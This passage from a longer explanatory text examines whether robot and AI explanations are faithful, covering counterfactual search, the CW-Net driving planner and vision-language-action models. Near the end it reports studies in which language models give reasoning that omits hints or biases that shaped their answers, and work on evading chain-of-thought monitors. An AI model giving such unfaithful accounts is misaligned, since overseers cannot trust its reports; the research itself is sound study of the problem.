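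Love and colleagues ran both models on their own computer. Phi4 has 14 billion parameters and this version of deepseek-r1 has 32 billion, so these figures do not measure frontier models. Each model also had to produce its explanation from one long prompt. Love and colleagues accept that dividing the work among several model calls might do better, but they expect invented facts and slow answers to persist, a prediction they did not test. The error rate could still fall considerably, even if no language model can avoid every error.

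The two methods also differed in that the search ran the robot's functions with altered values, while the language models had to work out the results from a description. A language model that could run the functions itself might do much better. Love and colleagues suggest using a language model to turn the caregiver's question into a formal query and to put the result into words, while the search still finds the reasons.

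### Choosing among 37 true answers

The search returned an average of 1.13 answers for the extremely frustrated user and 18.64 for the user without memory, with a maximum of 37 for the latter. Only one node in the tree reads frustration, whereas memory influences five, either directly or through the things it affects. Every answer is valid under the model, but 37 are more than a user would want to hear.

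A long list of reasons can repeat the same cause. In a small example from Love and colleagues, the list gives three reasons why a robot chose one action over another: a variable was false at the start, the same variable was still false later, and a second variable, which is always the opposite of the first, was true. A listener needs only one of these. The program could report the reason closest to the decision and leave the earlier ones for follow-up questions.

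That does not help when the list contains several separate causes. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, provide a way to compare them. They define nine properties one might want in a method for producing counterfactuals, such as always giving an answer, and prove which are compatible. The compatible combinations lead to five types of counterfactual.

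Their example is a program that decides where to take a friend, based on the weather and the friend's favourite activity:

| | Likes climbing | Likes reading | Likes skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

Two of the types are *necessary reasons*, which are facts about the present case that would change the decision if replaced by anything else. Hot weather is a necessary reason for the beach in every case, because the program never chooses the beach without it. Amgoud and Cooper call this a global reason. Mild weather is a necessary reason for taking a climber to the mountain, since hot weather would lead to the beach and freezing weather to the cinema. It is only a local reason, because a skier goes to the mountain when it is freezing.

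The other three types are *sufficient reasons*, which name a condition that would lead to a different decision. Suppose it is freezing and the program chooses the cinema for a friend who likes reading. If it had been hot, the program would not have chosen the cinema, whatever she liked. Amgoud and Cooper call this a sceptical reason. If she had liked skiing, the program would have chosen the mountain. They call this a credulous reason, because it depends on the freezing weather, and on a mild day the program would choose the cinema for a skier too. The third type is global and can include conditions that are already true. For example, freezing weather and a love of skiing together always rule out the cinema, and here the weather is already freezing.

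They argue that necessary reasons suit people best because they are short and there are fewer of them. "Because it was hot" covers both mild and freezing weather without listing them. They base this on earlier research into how people explain things and did not test the five types on listeners.

Necessary reasons do not always exist, however. The reader on the freezing day would still go to the cinema if the weather were mild, or if she liked climbing, or if the weather were mild and she liked skiing. So whichever part of her situation changes, the decision may stay the same. Amgoud and Cooper prove that a method that always gives an answer and mentions only what is true of the present case cannot guarantee that every change to what it mentions would alter the decision. Nearly all the methods they examined return credulous sufficient reasons, which always exist.

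The search in the memory exercise roughly belongs in that group too, since it accepts a change if at least one new value produces the foil. The fit is loose because the caregiver asks about a particular foil, while these definitions require only some different decision, and because changing one variable in a causal model can change others.

Love and colleagues suggest shortening the list by keeping only variables for which every change produces the foil. This comes close to requiring necessary reasons, so it will sometimes leave the list empty. It could also remove the right answer. The robot ended the task at a frustration of 0.8 and would presumably have done the same at 0.9. Since not every change in frustration leads to a repeat, the filter would remove frustration from the list.

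Grouping the values would solve this. If the program treated frustration as either "above 0.7" or "0.7 or below", every change would produce the foil and the answer would pass the filter. The answer would also be clearer, because the caregiver would learn the limit from "because his frustration was above 0.7", whereas "because his frustration was 0.8" suggests that 0.8 is special. If nothing passes the filter, the robot can still give a weaker reason, but it should say "one thing that would have changed my decision" to show that there were others.

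Another option is to favour causes that the listener can do something about. For example, a caregiver can ask for shorter sequences but can't restore a man's memory. Love and colleagues mention this filter and a preference for likely situations over unlikely ones, but they built neither into the search. They also left studies with listeners for later. In *Causal explanations for robot decisions and beliefs*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2026) discuss how to fit such explanations into a conversation between a person and a robot.

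Whoever sets the filter also influences what gets blamed for a failure. The robot chooses the length of each sequence, so if a user with a poor memory fails, the list could contain both "his memory was poor" and "I chose a sequence of eight symbols". A manufacturer could make the robot always pick the answer about the user without making it say anything false. To notice this, an outsider would need the full list, the rule that selected from it, and the answer the caregiver heard.

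## A self-driving car whose planner must pass through named concepts

The search in the memory exercise worked because the designers had named the things the robot's decisions depended on, such as frustration. A neural driving planner has only unnamed, learned numbers. An engineer could record them all when the car stopped and still be unable to answer "why did you stop instead of driving on?"

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, rebuilt the last stage of such a planner so that it must choose using scores for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The researchers, from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional, call the method CW-Net (concept-wrapper network) and tested it on a real car. *Nature* published the work on 2 September 2026. The design and figures described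 here come from the first preprint, from November 2024, except those taken from a later account.

### From a scene to a path

The car's software has three stages. Perception turns the sensor readings into a description of the car, the other road users, the map and the route. Planning uses this description to choose a trajectory. Control then steers and brakes to follow it.

Before the researchers changed it, the planner worked in four steps:

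1. An encoder H turned the description of the scene into a list of numbers, h.
2. A generator G proposed a set of candidate trajectories.
3. A second encoder E combined the scene with each candidate τ, producing one list of numbers per candidate.
4. A reward layer R turned each list into a single score, r = R(E(h, τ)), and the car followed the candidate with the highest score.

The score measures how closely a candidate resembles what a human driver would do in that situation. The planner learned it from 80 hours of expert driving by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people favour from how they behave. Strictly speaking, this planner stops behind a stationary lorry because the drivers in its training data would have stopped there.

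CW-Net keeps the first three steps and replaces the fourth with two new layers. A concept classifier C gives each candidate a score for every concept, and a reward layer R′ calculates the reward from those scores alone, so that r′ = R′(C(E(h, τ))). C is called a concept bottleneck because the information the encoders extract from the scene can affect the choice only through it. *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock* (2024) had already used a concept bottleneck to predict and explain a vehicle's control commands.

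Kenny and colleagues froze the rest of the network and trained the two new layers together. They trained one layer's concept scores to match labels for the type of situation in each training scene, and the other layer's rewards to favour the trajectory that the original planner had picked. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the training data for the concepts consisted of 130 million example scenes, each labelled with several concepts.

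In simulations on nuPlan, a large public benchmark, the rebuilt planner came within 1% of the original on every measure. The original was competitive with the best entries in the nuPlan challenge, although it was slightly weak at starting from a standstill.

The concept predictions were much less accurate. On scenes held back from training, the classifier found 77% of the labelled concepts, but only 23% of the concepts it assigned matched the labels. Anyone watching the concept scores should therefore expect many false alarms.

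CW-Net's explanations describe the rebuilt planner. The original planner chose its paths without these concepts, so the explanations can only suggest why the original chose a path. The two planners have similar averages but could still differ in rare situations, which is when people are most likely to ask for an explanation.

### The traffic cone and the parked cars

The road tests took place on a closed course or private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, accompanied by a support engineer and a researcher. A screen showed the objects the car had detected, its planned trajectory in green and a percentage for each concept. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, explains that the team used an earlier experimental planner with "notable gaps", which gave CW-Net behaviour to explain.

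At one spot the car kept stopping next to a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. But the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. They then stretched the recordings with and without the cone in time to line them up, and compared them. The distance between the two concept curves was 1.12 and between the two speed curves 1.6, compared with an average of more than 200 for randomly chosen events.

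If the driver's explanation were right, the car would have kept going once the cone was gone, but it didn't. This rules out the cone as a necessary cause, but it does not show that the stopped-vehicle concept was the cause. Something else about that spot could have raised the concept's score and also favoured braking through other concepts. The evidence for the stopped-vehicle concept is that its score rose just before the car braked, and the planner could base its choice only on concept scores.

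Kenny and colleagues say that the planner was hallucinating a stopped vehicle. As with the broken battery gauge, the faithful answer reports the reading: "My planner scored this as approaching a stopped vehicle." If someone then asks why the planner gave the empty road that score, CW-Net cannot answer, as Kenny and colleagues acknowledge. An earlier version of their method compared each situation with particular training scenes, so it could at least have shown an example of what the planner was matching.

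In another test, the car repeatedly stopped just before a pedestrian pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought it was stopping for the zone, but the concept that scored high was "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. When the driver steered the car away from them by hand and switched self-driving back on, the score fell and the car set off.

This test is weaker evidence for CW-Net than it looks, even though the driver's action changed what the car did. The researchers used a variant in which the concept classifier ran alongside the planner and its scores did not affect the planner's choice. The scores could therefore predict the stop without helping to cause it. The experiment is still evidence that the parked cars mattered, although moving the self-driving car also changed its position relative to everything else, including the zone. Moving the parked cars instead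 would have been a cleaner test.

### The cyclist the planner could not take into account

In the last set of tests, the driver switched on self-driving while approaching a cyclist, who was either crossing, swaying or standing still. The driver chose an approach speed that felt safe. The car stopped safely every time, so there seemed to be nothing to explain.

However, the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout. The driver gradually noticed this and became more careful, switching to self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis showed that the perception stage had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists and was choosing trajectories that would have hit them. Separate built-in rules had overridden the planner and stopped the car.

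The driver was right that the car stopped for the cyclist, but the emergency braking backup had stopped it, not the planner. Someone crossing the road might only need to know that the car stops. The driver also needs to know which system stopped it, because the two leave different margins for error. According to MIT News, the emergency braking started when the car got too close. A driver who believes that the planner has already accounted for the cyclist might let the car approach faster, leaving the backup less room to stop it.

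The true answer to "why did you stop instead of driving on?" was that the safety rules had overruled the planner, whose own path led into the cyclist. CW-Net could not have given this answer because the safety rules act after the planner has finished, and no concept in CW-Net's list represents them. Its explanation only gave the driver a reason to be suspicious.

Even that reason was ambiguous, because a low cyclist score could mean either that the planner had no information about the cyclist or that the classifier had failed to pick out information that was there. Only the later analysis could distinguish the two. Kenny and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the paper that there may have been too few training scenes with cyclists, or that their training method had not worked well for those scenes. More scenes alone would not help a planner that receives no usable information about cyclists.

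The same gap could produce a misleading explanation. Suppose a van had been parked beside the cyclist and the screen had shown "close to another vehicle: 80%" as the car braked. The percentage would have correctly reported the planner's score, but passengers would have taken it as the reason for the stop, even though it had nothing to do with the braking.

A driver needs to know which part of the software made the car stop. In this case the car could have recorded each time the safety rules overruled the planner and shown "safety brake: planner overruled" on the screen, which would be easier to build than a concept layer. Similar problems can arise before planning begins. If the perception system detects a vehicle that isn't there, the planner may correctly report that the car is close to one, but the fault will be in perception, which the concepts don't describe.

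### What the explanations did for people

The road tests show that the display can change a driver's behaviour, but they had no comparison group, and the driver needed several runs to notice that the cyclist score was low. Kenny and colleagues therefore ran an online study in which 120 participants saw simulated versions of the three situations. One group saw CW-Net's explanation, while a control group saw a generic one so that both had something to read. Participants then rated how far they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief.

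The average rating was 3.37 with the CW-Net explanation and 5.46 with the generic one (standard deviations 1.63 and 0.89, p < 0.001). The two averages were about one and a half standard deviations apart (Cohen's d = 1.58), which is a very large effect for a psychological experiment.

However, as in the study of the shopping robot's answers, no participant saw a false explanation. The driver was wrong in all three situations, so a false explanation, such as blaming a pothole for the stop by the cone, might have lowered agreement just as much.

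Predicting what the car will do next is a better test of understanding, and the researchers later used that test too. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, one online study had nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts. Another analysed 99 people who had passed attention checks, and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The explanations improved predictions of the car's behaviour in both studies, including predictions of surprising events in the larger one. Neither The Rundown nor MIT News gives the size of the improvement.

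Speed and steering make a demanding comparison because they are useful clues to what a car is about to do. But in the larger study, the recordings of public roads came from a car that a person was driving. If participants had to predict that person's driving, their success would show that the concepts summarise traffic situations well, but not that they are the planner's reasons.

According to The Rundown, the researchers' project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept covering a limited range of scenarios and one type of planner. Drivers needed time to interpret the percentages, and the researchers warn that a display in a production car must not distract drivers. Nobody has shown that CW-Net reduces crashes.

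### What a concept score can hide

Kenny and colleagues call their explanations causally faithful because the planner's final choice depends only on the concept scores. Tomov contrasts this with systems that explain driving in fluent sentences that may be easy to understand but inaccurate. The claim correctly describes how the parts are connected in the main version of CW-Net, where the choice would stay the same if all the concept scores did.

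But a score can carry information about something other than its named concept, which researchers call *concept leakage*. Imagine that the classifier scores "close to cyclist" at −5 when the road bends left and −7 when it bends right, with no cyclist in either case. The screen would show these as about 0.7% and 0.1%, and a driver would read both as "no cyclist". The reward layer receives the original scores, however, and could learn to use the difference to choose a direction. The decision would still pass through the named concepts, but the reward layer would be using the cyclist score to detect the bend.

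CW-Net's training gives good reason to suspect some leakage. The classifier and the reward layer learn together, and the reward layer has to reproduce the choices of a planner that used far more information than the concepts describe. Any extra information the classifier can fit into its scores will help the reward layer reproduce those choices.

The labels also seem too coarse, because they describe types of scene, while the planner has to choose between trajectories in the same scene. If the classifier scored every candidate only by its scene, all the candidates would have the same scores and the reward layer could not choose between them. The choice must therefore rest on differences that the scene labels do not define. Some of these differences may still fit the concept's name. For instance, a path that swings wide of a parked car could reasonably score lower on "close to another vehicle".

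Other concept scores may reflect the manoeuvre more than the road. Human drivers usually slow down when approaching a stopped vehicle, so a trajectory could score highly on that concept partly because it slows down. The screen shows the scores for the planner's selected trajectory. At the traffic cone, the high score may have reflected the planned braking as well as whatever the planner had detected ahead. The explanation "I stopped because I was approaching a stopped vehicle" would then be partly circular.

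The test results are consistent with leakage but don't prove it. A planner that relied on the plain meaning of its concepts should drive worse when most of the concepts it assigns are wrong, yet this one drove almost exactly like the original. Some of the apparent wrong concepts may be faults in the labels, which might omit concepts that do apply. One test would be to round every score to yes or no before it reached the reward layer. If the car then drove much worse, the planner must have been using some of the detail lost in rounding.

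### Why not the other path?

The percentages on the screen describe the path the car took. They do not show why it rejected another path, or even whether a concept counted for or against the choice. In the following invented example, the reward layer doubles the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" and subtracts the score for "close to another vehicle".

| Candidate | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Reward |
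|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 2 | 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Drive on | 1 | 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

The car brakes. The correct answer to "why did you not drive on?" mentions only the stopped vehicle, which gave braking a lead of two points. If the braking path had scored 1 for that concept, as the other path did, its reward would have fallen to 1 and the car would have driven on. The nearby-vehicle concept counted against braking. But if the screen converted each score to a probability in the usual way, it would show 88% for the stopped vehicle and 73% for the nearby one, and both would look like reasons to brake.

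CW-Net already calculates concept scores and a reward for every candidate, so it could make this comparison without planning again, which the warehouse system had to do. But the foil has to be among the candidates. If the generator never proposed the path the passenger had in mind, the correct answer is that the planner did not consider it, and the concepts cannot explain why.

Testing a contrastive answer means changing a concept's score and letting the planner choose again. The preprint reports no test of this kind, and neither do the accounts by MIT News, Tomov and The Rundown. In the road tests, the researchers instead changed the physical scene by removing a cone or moving the car.

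Physical tests have the advantage of including the whole vehicle. Changing a concept score could not have revealed the brake that saved the cyclist, unless somebody also noticed that the car's movement no longer matched its plan. But physical tests need a closed course, and removing the cone could only rule out one explanation. To test the remaining explanation, the researchers could have replayed the recorded scene, lowered the stopped-vehicle score and checked whether the planner still chose to brake.

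Someone using that intervention to find out what would have happened "if the planner had seen no stopped vehicle" might give every candidate path the same low score for that concept. In the example above, setting both scores to −3 gives rewards of −7 for braking and −6 for driving on, so the car drives on. But the car also drives on if both scores are set to +3, as if there were certainly a vehicle ahead, because the rewards are then 5 and 6. Equal scores cancel out when the reward is a simple weighted sum, so to get a sensible answer, the person would have to decide how the change should affect each path.

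A more complicated reward layer might not have this problem, but it could respond strangely to combinations of scores that CW-Net's classifier would never give, because CW-Net was trained only on scores that the classifier had produced. Researchers would need to check the results of changed scores against physical tests before a car could use those results to answer passengers.

### Whether a planner needs explicit symbols

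Arnold and colleagues argue for explicit rules and goals because they worry that any explanation from an opaque system would be only a story about its decisions. CW-Net weakens that argument because its main version makes decisions through named quantities that an outsider can record, and the car drives about as well as before. However, the planner got some help from explicit symbols, since the perception stage gives it a description of separate objects rather than raw camera images.

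The names are still less dependable than those in an explicit system. ShopWorld's ban on stealing is defined by a logical formula, so anyone who can read the logic can check what it means. "Approaching stopped vehicle" means whatever raises that score in the trained network, which somebody has to discover by testing, and in the traffic cone case an empty stretch of road raised it.

The concepts are also only types of situation, whereas Arnold and colleagues want explanations to cover purposes and norms. If the car waited behind a parked van because overtaking would have meant crossing a solid line, CW-Net could report the line only if someone had made it a concept. It could not give obeying the law as the car's purpose, because the planner's only objective is to resemble human drivers. A designer could easily add that explanation to the display, but it would be no more faithful than the patrol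 robot's stated concern for safety.

However, explicit rules don't guarantee that the driver gets an explanation either. The car stopped for the cyclist because of its rules, and an engineer could probably have stated the relevant one in a sentence. The driver learned about the rules only from the later analysis, because nobody had connected them to the screen.

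## Answers that are scripted or composed by a language model

The concept scores on the test car's screen came from its planner, even when they were hard to interpret. Many robots give explanations that don't come from their decision process. An engineer may have written the explanation in advance, or a language model may have composed it afterwards, and people can find it just as convincing as one that came from the planner.

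### Reasons with nothing in them

The best-known evidence that people accept empty reasons is an experiment reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978). Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had someone ask to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. When the favour was small, 60% agreed without hearing a reason, 94% agreed if the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed if the person said "because I have to make copies". Psychologists call this last kind of reason *placebic*, after the placebo pill, because it adds no information to the request.

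With a larger favour, the empty reason no longer helped. When people heard no reason or the empty one, 24% agreed, compared with 42% when they heard about the rush. In *Mindlessness or Mindfulness* (1985), Folkes partly repeated the experiment and found that people paid some attention to content even for small favours. They agreed more readily when the reason was outside the asker's control. "I stopped because I had to stop" might therefore satisfy a customer whose parcel is a minute late, but probably not a wheelchair user stuck in the road.

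Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested the idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food, and received no explanation, an empty one or a real one. Empty explanations produced similar levels of trust to real ones, though with 30 people in three groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. It still shows why researchers learn little about the content of a robot's explanation by comparing it with no explanation.

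### Apologies after a mistake

Trust-repair scripts are lines that a robot speaks after an error to regain people's trust. Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested some in *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), using a simulated office evacuation in which a robot had already guided people badly. An apology or a promise to do better did not help straight after the mistake, but the same words did help later, when the robot was asking people to follow it again. The robot's ability to find the exit had not changed, so its guidance gave people no new reason to trust it.

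Scripted answers also have limits when a robot keeps making errors. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had a robot co-worker make repeated mistakes and follow them with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of these fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy, which is reasonable given that they kept seeing it fail. Denials did worst. Explanations did about as well as apologies and promises, which suggests that an explanation can work as little more than a polite gesture.

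*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021) tested whether explanations help people work out how to fix a robot's failure. In the study, 45 people watched simulations of a robot failing at tasks in an office, and heard either no explanation, one scripted by the researchers, or one generated by a trained model. Both kinds of explanation covered the context of the failure and the robot's earlier actions, and both helped people identify what had gone wrong and what would solve it. The study found no difference between the scripted and generated versions, although its groups of 12 to 15 people were too small to reveal a small one. Fixed wording can therefore be useful, provided that the system selects the right wording for the failure that occurred.

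### Three jobs for a language model

A language model can produce a fresh sentence for every question, which makes its answers sound less scripted. How much they can be relied on depends on the job it does. Take the memory-exercise robot that ended the task because its estimate of the user's frustration was above 0.7:

- **Rewording:** the causal search finds the reason, and the language model turns it into a sentence for the caregiver.
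- **Composing:** the language model reads the robot's log and a description of its behaviour tree, and works out the reason itself.
- **Deciding:** the language model chooses what the robot does and writes down its reasons as part of the same process.

Rewording is the easiest to check, because an outsider can compare the sentence with the computed answer. It can still introduce errors. "He was getting upset" omits the threshold, and "he was getting upset and making mistakes" adds a cause the search did not find.

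Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, show one way to prevent such additions. Their system is not a robot but a program that recognises emotions in faces by scoring each facial muscle movement from 0 to 1. The program makes the language model less likely to mention any movement that scores below 0.5, and the penalty grows as the score falls. If the researchers remove a movement from the scores, it disappears from the explanation. When the model wrote without this constraint, its explanations did not follow the scores in this way.

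Restricting the language model to translating the scores does not correct them, though, so any errors carry over into the explanation. The system also needs a map of which facial movements indicate which emotions. When it used a map learned from data, the movements it relied on agreed poorly with those present in the faces, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is best. With a verified map, agreement rose to 0.59.

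Having a language model compose answers from logs is more flexible than scripting them, but less reliable. Love and colleagues describe several such systems. One gives the model the agent's current beliefs and goals, along with its conversation with the user. Another adds execution logs and a profile of the listener, and a third supplies the behaviour tree and a list of assumptions that have failed. None of these designs ensures that the answer matches the tree, and in the memory exercise even the better language model gave wrong reasons about two times in five.

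LeMasurier, Tagliamonte and colleagues compared generated answers with fill-in-the-blank sentences in *Templated vs. Generative* (2024). According to Love and colleagues' summary, people found the generated explanations of the behaviour tree less understandable and less trustworthy than the templated ones. Language models have improved a great deal since, so the preference may have changed, but better writing could also make a wrong reason harder to notice.

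The case for language models is strongest where formal systems cannot parse the question. The shopping robot's parser accepted only a narrow set of sentences, whereas a caregiver might ask, "Why did you give up on him like that?" A language model can infer that the foil is probably showing the sequence again and pass that question to the search. The answer can include the assumed foil so that the caregiver can correct it. Some questions, such as whether the robot was being unkind, will have no formal counterpart. For those, a composed answer may be the best available, and the robot should label it as an interpretation of the log.

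### A car that writes its reason before it steers

Rewording and composing both start after the robot has decided. Some newer models write their reasons before acting, which seems to remove the problem because the model can use the text when choosing its action. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one such driving model. It is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and produces movements.

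The language part of Alpamayo-R1 receives camera images and the car's recent motion, and writes a short account of what the car should do and why, in the style of "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side of our lane". A second network, called the action expert, then generates the car's path for about the next six seconds, using the language part's internal record of the images, the motion and the written reason. Information about the truck can therefore reach the path through the sentence or directly from the images. The rebuilt planner in the previous case lacked this second route.

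The model learned to write reasons from 700,000 labelled video clips. For each clip, a person or another AI model picked the car's manoeuvre from a fixed list, then wrote a reason that mentioned only things visible in the two seconds before the manoeuvre. The labellers judged from the recording why the car acted, so the model directly learns which reason a labeller would give.

NVIDIA noticed that the text and the path could disagree. In one example, the text called for the car to stop and then accelerate, but in the planned path it stopped and never moved off. The researchers therefore added a second round of training, using reinforcement learning. One reward came from another AI model, which graded how well the text matched the labelled reason. Another reward was for text that matched the path. A program converted the path into simple manoeuvres such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left",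 and parsed the text for the behaviour it described. The model earned 1 if the two matched in both speed and steering, and 0 if they did not or if the program could not parse the text.

| Training of a small version of the model | Grade for the text (0–5) | Consistency (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled clips only | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| Added reward for the text | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Added rewards for the text and for consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 |

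In the middle row, training improved the text by almost half but made it a less accurate description of what the car was about to do. Judging explanations by reading them can therefore be misleading.

### Why agreement is not enough

Even a consistency score of 1 would not show that the written reason caused the car's action. A passenger watching the road might say "we're stopping for the red light" whenever the driver is about to brake. The remark would always match the car's behaviour, but the car would stop even if the passenger kept quiet, because the red light causes both the remark and the braking. Similarly, the images could cause a driving model to write "stop" and, separately, to generate a path that stops.

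Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) make this point formally in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* They call written reasoning faithful in the strict sense if the action depends on the images only through that reasoning. Changing the written decision from "lane keeping" to "turn right" would then have to make the car turn right, whatever the images showed. They prove that a model which meets this standard is always consistent. A consistent model doesn't always meet the standard, because it can write reasons that match its path but compute the path without using them.

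Better driving doesn't show that a model's written reasons are the ones it acted on. NVIDIA found that adding written reasons reduced the error in predicted paths on difficult scenes from 0.994 to 0.868 metres. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning that improves performance *functional*, and distinguish it from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model made its decision. They also compared versions of Alpamayo, NVIDIA's driving model, with and without reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. An annotator judged whether the two texts differed and whether each fitted the scene. The version with reinforcement learning often predicted better paths even where its text was no better, and sometimes where it was worse.

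Foutter and colleagues train for consistency because changing each reasoning step and observing the result would be impractical during training. Their program checks five links, including whether the description fits the images, whether the justification follows from the description, and whether the path carries out the decision. These checks catch explanations that contradict themselves, but Foutter and colleagues prove that passing them does not guarantee an explanation is faithful.

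### Changing the reason and watching the path

The direct test is to change only the text and see whether the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues did this with four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). They deleted the text, replaced it with a decision from another scene, or had a language model rewrite the decision. In one rewrite, "nudge left" because of a truck on the right became "nudge right" because of a truck on the left.

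Even a harmless change of wording can shift a path slightly. For each scene, the researchers therefore also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect. They measured the average distance between matching points on the old and new paths, and compared it with the shift from blanking the cameras. The main results, in metres, were:

| Model | Text deleted | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
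|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.450 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 2.37 |
| ORION | 0.178 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION mostly responded to whether any text was present. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo-1.5, a later model in NVIDIA's series, responded to the text's meaning, and Alpamayo-R1 did so less consistently. Manalu and colleagues call the link weak because even the largest effect was only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is a little harsh, because a nudge within a lane moves a car only a small distance, so the path could follow the new text fully and still shift by less than a metre.

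In the Alpamayo-1.5 row, false text changed the car's path, but deleting the text made almost no difference. A likely explanation is that the model uses both the images and the text, and that the two usually indicate the same path. The images are then enough to determine the path when the text is deleted, but false text conflicts with them. The text can therefore change the path Alpamayo-1.5 chooses even if the model didn't need it to choose the original path.

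AutoVLA's path usually agreed with its stated decision but barely depended on it. Manalu and colleagues took scenes in which a model had written that it would go left or right, and checked on which side its path ended. On the same set of scenes as in the table, AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 cases, which would score highly on a consistency check. But replacing its decision with one from another scene moved the path only about a centimetre more than paraphrasing the decision did.

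The two Alpamayo models did no better than a coin toss on this check, with 59 matches out of 121 for R1 and 71 out of 155 for 1.5. The R1 result does not contradict NVIDIA's 0.85, because the version tested had not been trained with reinforcement learning, but 1.5 had been. The check may also undercount matches. If a car nudges left round a truck, returns to its lane and then follows a bend to the right, it will end up on the right, and the check counts that as a contradiction.

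### Removing the truck

A written reason can name the true cause of an action without helping to produce it, just as a passenger can correctly say that a car is stopping for a red light without influencing the car. Editing the text shows whether the decision depends on it, but testing whether the reason is true requires changing the thing it mentions.

Manalu and colleagues did this too, by erasing from the camera images objects that the models had cited and then running the models again. The new text never cited the missing object, but the path did not always change. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. If someone had asked "why did you nudge right rather than stay in the middle?", citing the truck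 would have been convincing but, on this evidence, wrong. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, give a more favourable picture of the same model, Alpamayo-1.5. In one scene, the model wrote that it should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green, although the car was turning left and its arrow was yellow. When the researchers replaced this reason with a sentence about the yellow arrow, the model planned to slow to a stop. They also built a second model that predicts whether an unfinished sentence will be correct and steers the wording if not. An AI judge rated 90.0% of the reasons correct with this steering, up from 75.9% without it.

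In simulated driving, the corrected model wrote more than twice as many statements about braking on 300 difficult clips, and the total amount it slowed after such statements nearly tripled. Collisions on those clips fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. But the researchers had chosen clips where the uncorrected model strayed far from the recorded route, and rerunning the worst cases is likely to show some improvement even without the correction. Across all 888 clips, the percentages correspond to a fall from 144 collisions to 136, which could be chance.

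Text had some influence on Alpamayo-1.5 in both experiments. The strength of that influence may differ partly because Karnik and colleagues looked at braking, while the coin-toss result concerned left and right. The text could affect the car's speed more than its steering, although neither study tested this directly.

### When a robot arm needs its own words

Karnik and colleagues found much less influence in DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm. It writes a few sentences about the scene and its next move before every ten steps of action. The researchers ran the same 100 simulated tasks with different text in place of the model's own:

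| Text given to the arm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | 86 |
| Correct reasoning | 89 |
| Reasoning with the chosen action reversed | 91 |
| Gibberish | 90 |
| None | 91 |

A sample of 100 tasks is too small to rule out real differences of up to about ten points. The arm's movements did change when its text changed, but not in the direction the text described. When the model wrote that it would release an object, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened. If someone asked this robot why it had not let go, the answer could be clear and relevant but have no reliable connection to what the gripper did.

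The same model relied on its reasoning text far more in a set of tasks where the scene alone did not show what to do. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found that correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success lost to a garbled instruction. Faithfulness can therefore vary from one decision to the next, so a model whose answers are faithful on average may still give an unfaithful one.

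Language models without bodies can also give explanations that leave out what influenced their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote explanations that did not mention the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints in questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are dated. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, is more hopeful about tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its reasoning, because the steps it depends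 on then have to appear in the text. Much everyday driving is probably not such a task, because the model can draw a good path from the images alone.

An investigator with a car's recording and its software could run these tests on a single disputed answer. They could erase the truck from the recording and rerun the software to see whether the car still nudges right, then restore the truck, change the sentence the car wrote, and run it again. Until someone has done that, the car can accurately report only what it wrote: "Before I steered, I wrote that a truck was blocking the left side." This answer is less satisfying than "I moved because of the truck", but anyone can check it against the log.

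## Two experiments on whether contrastive answers help people

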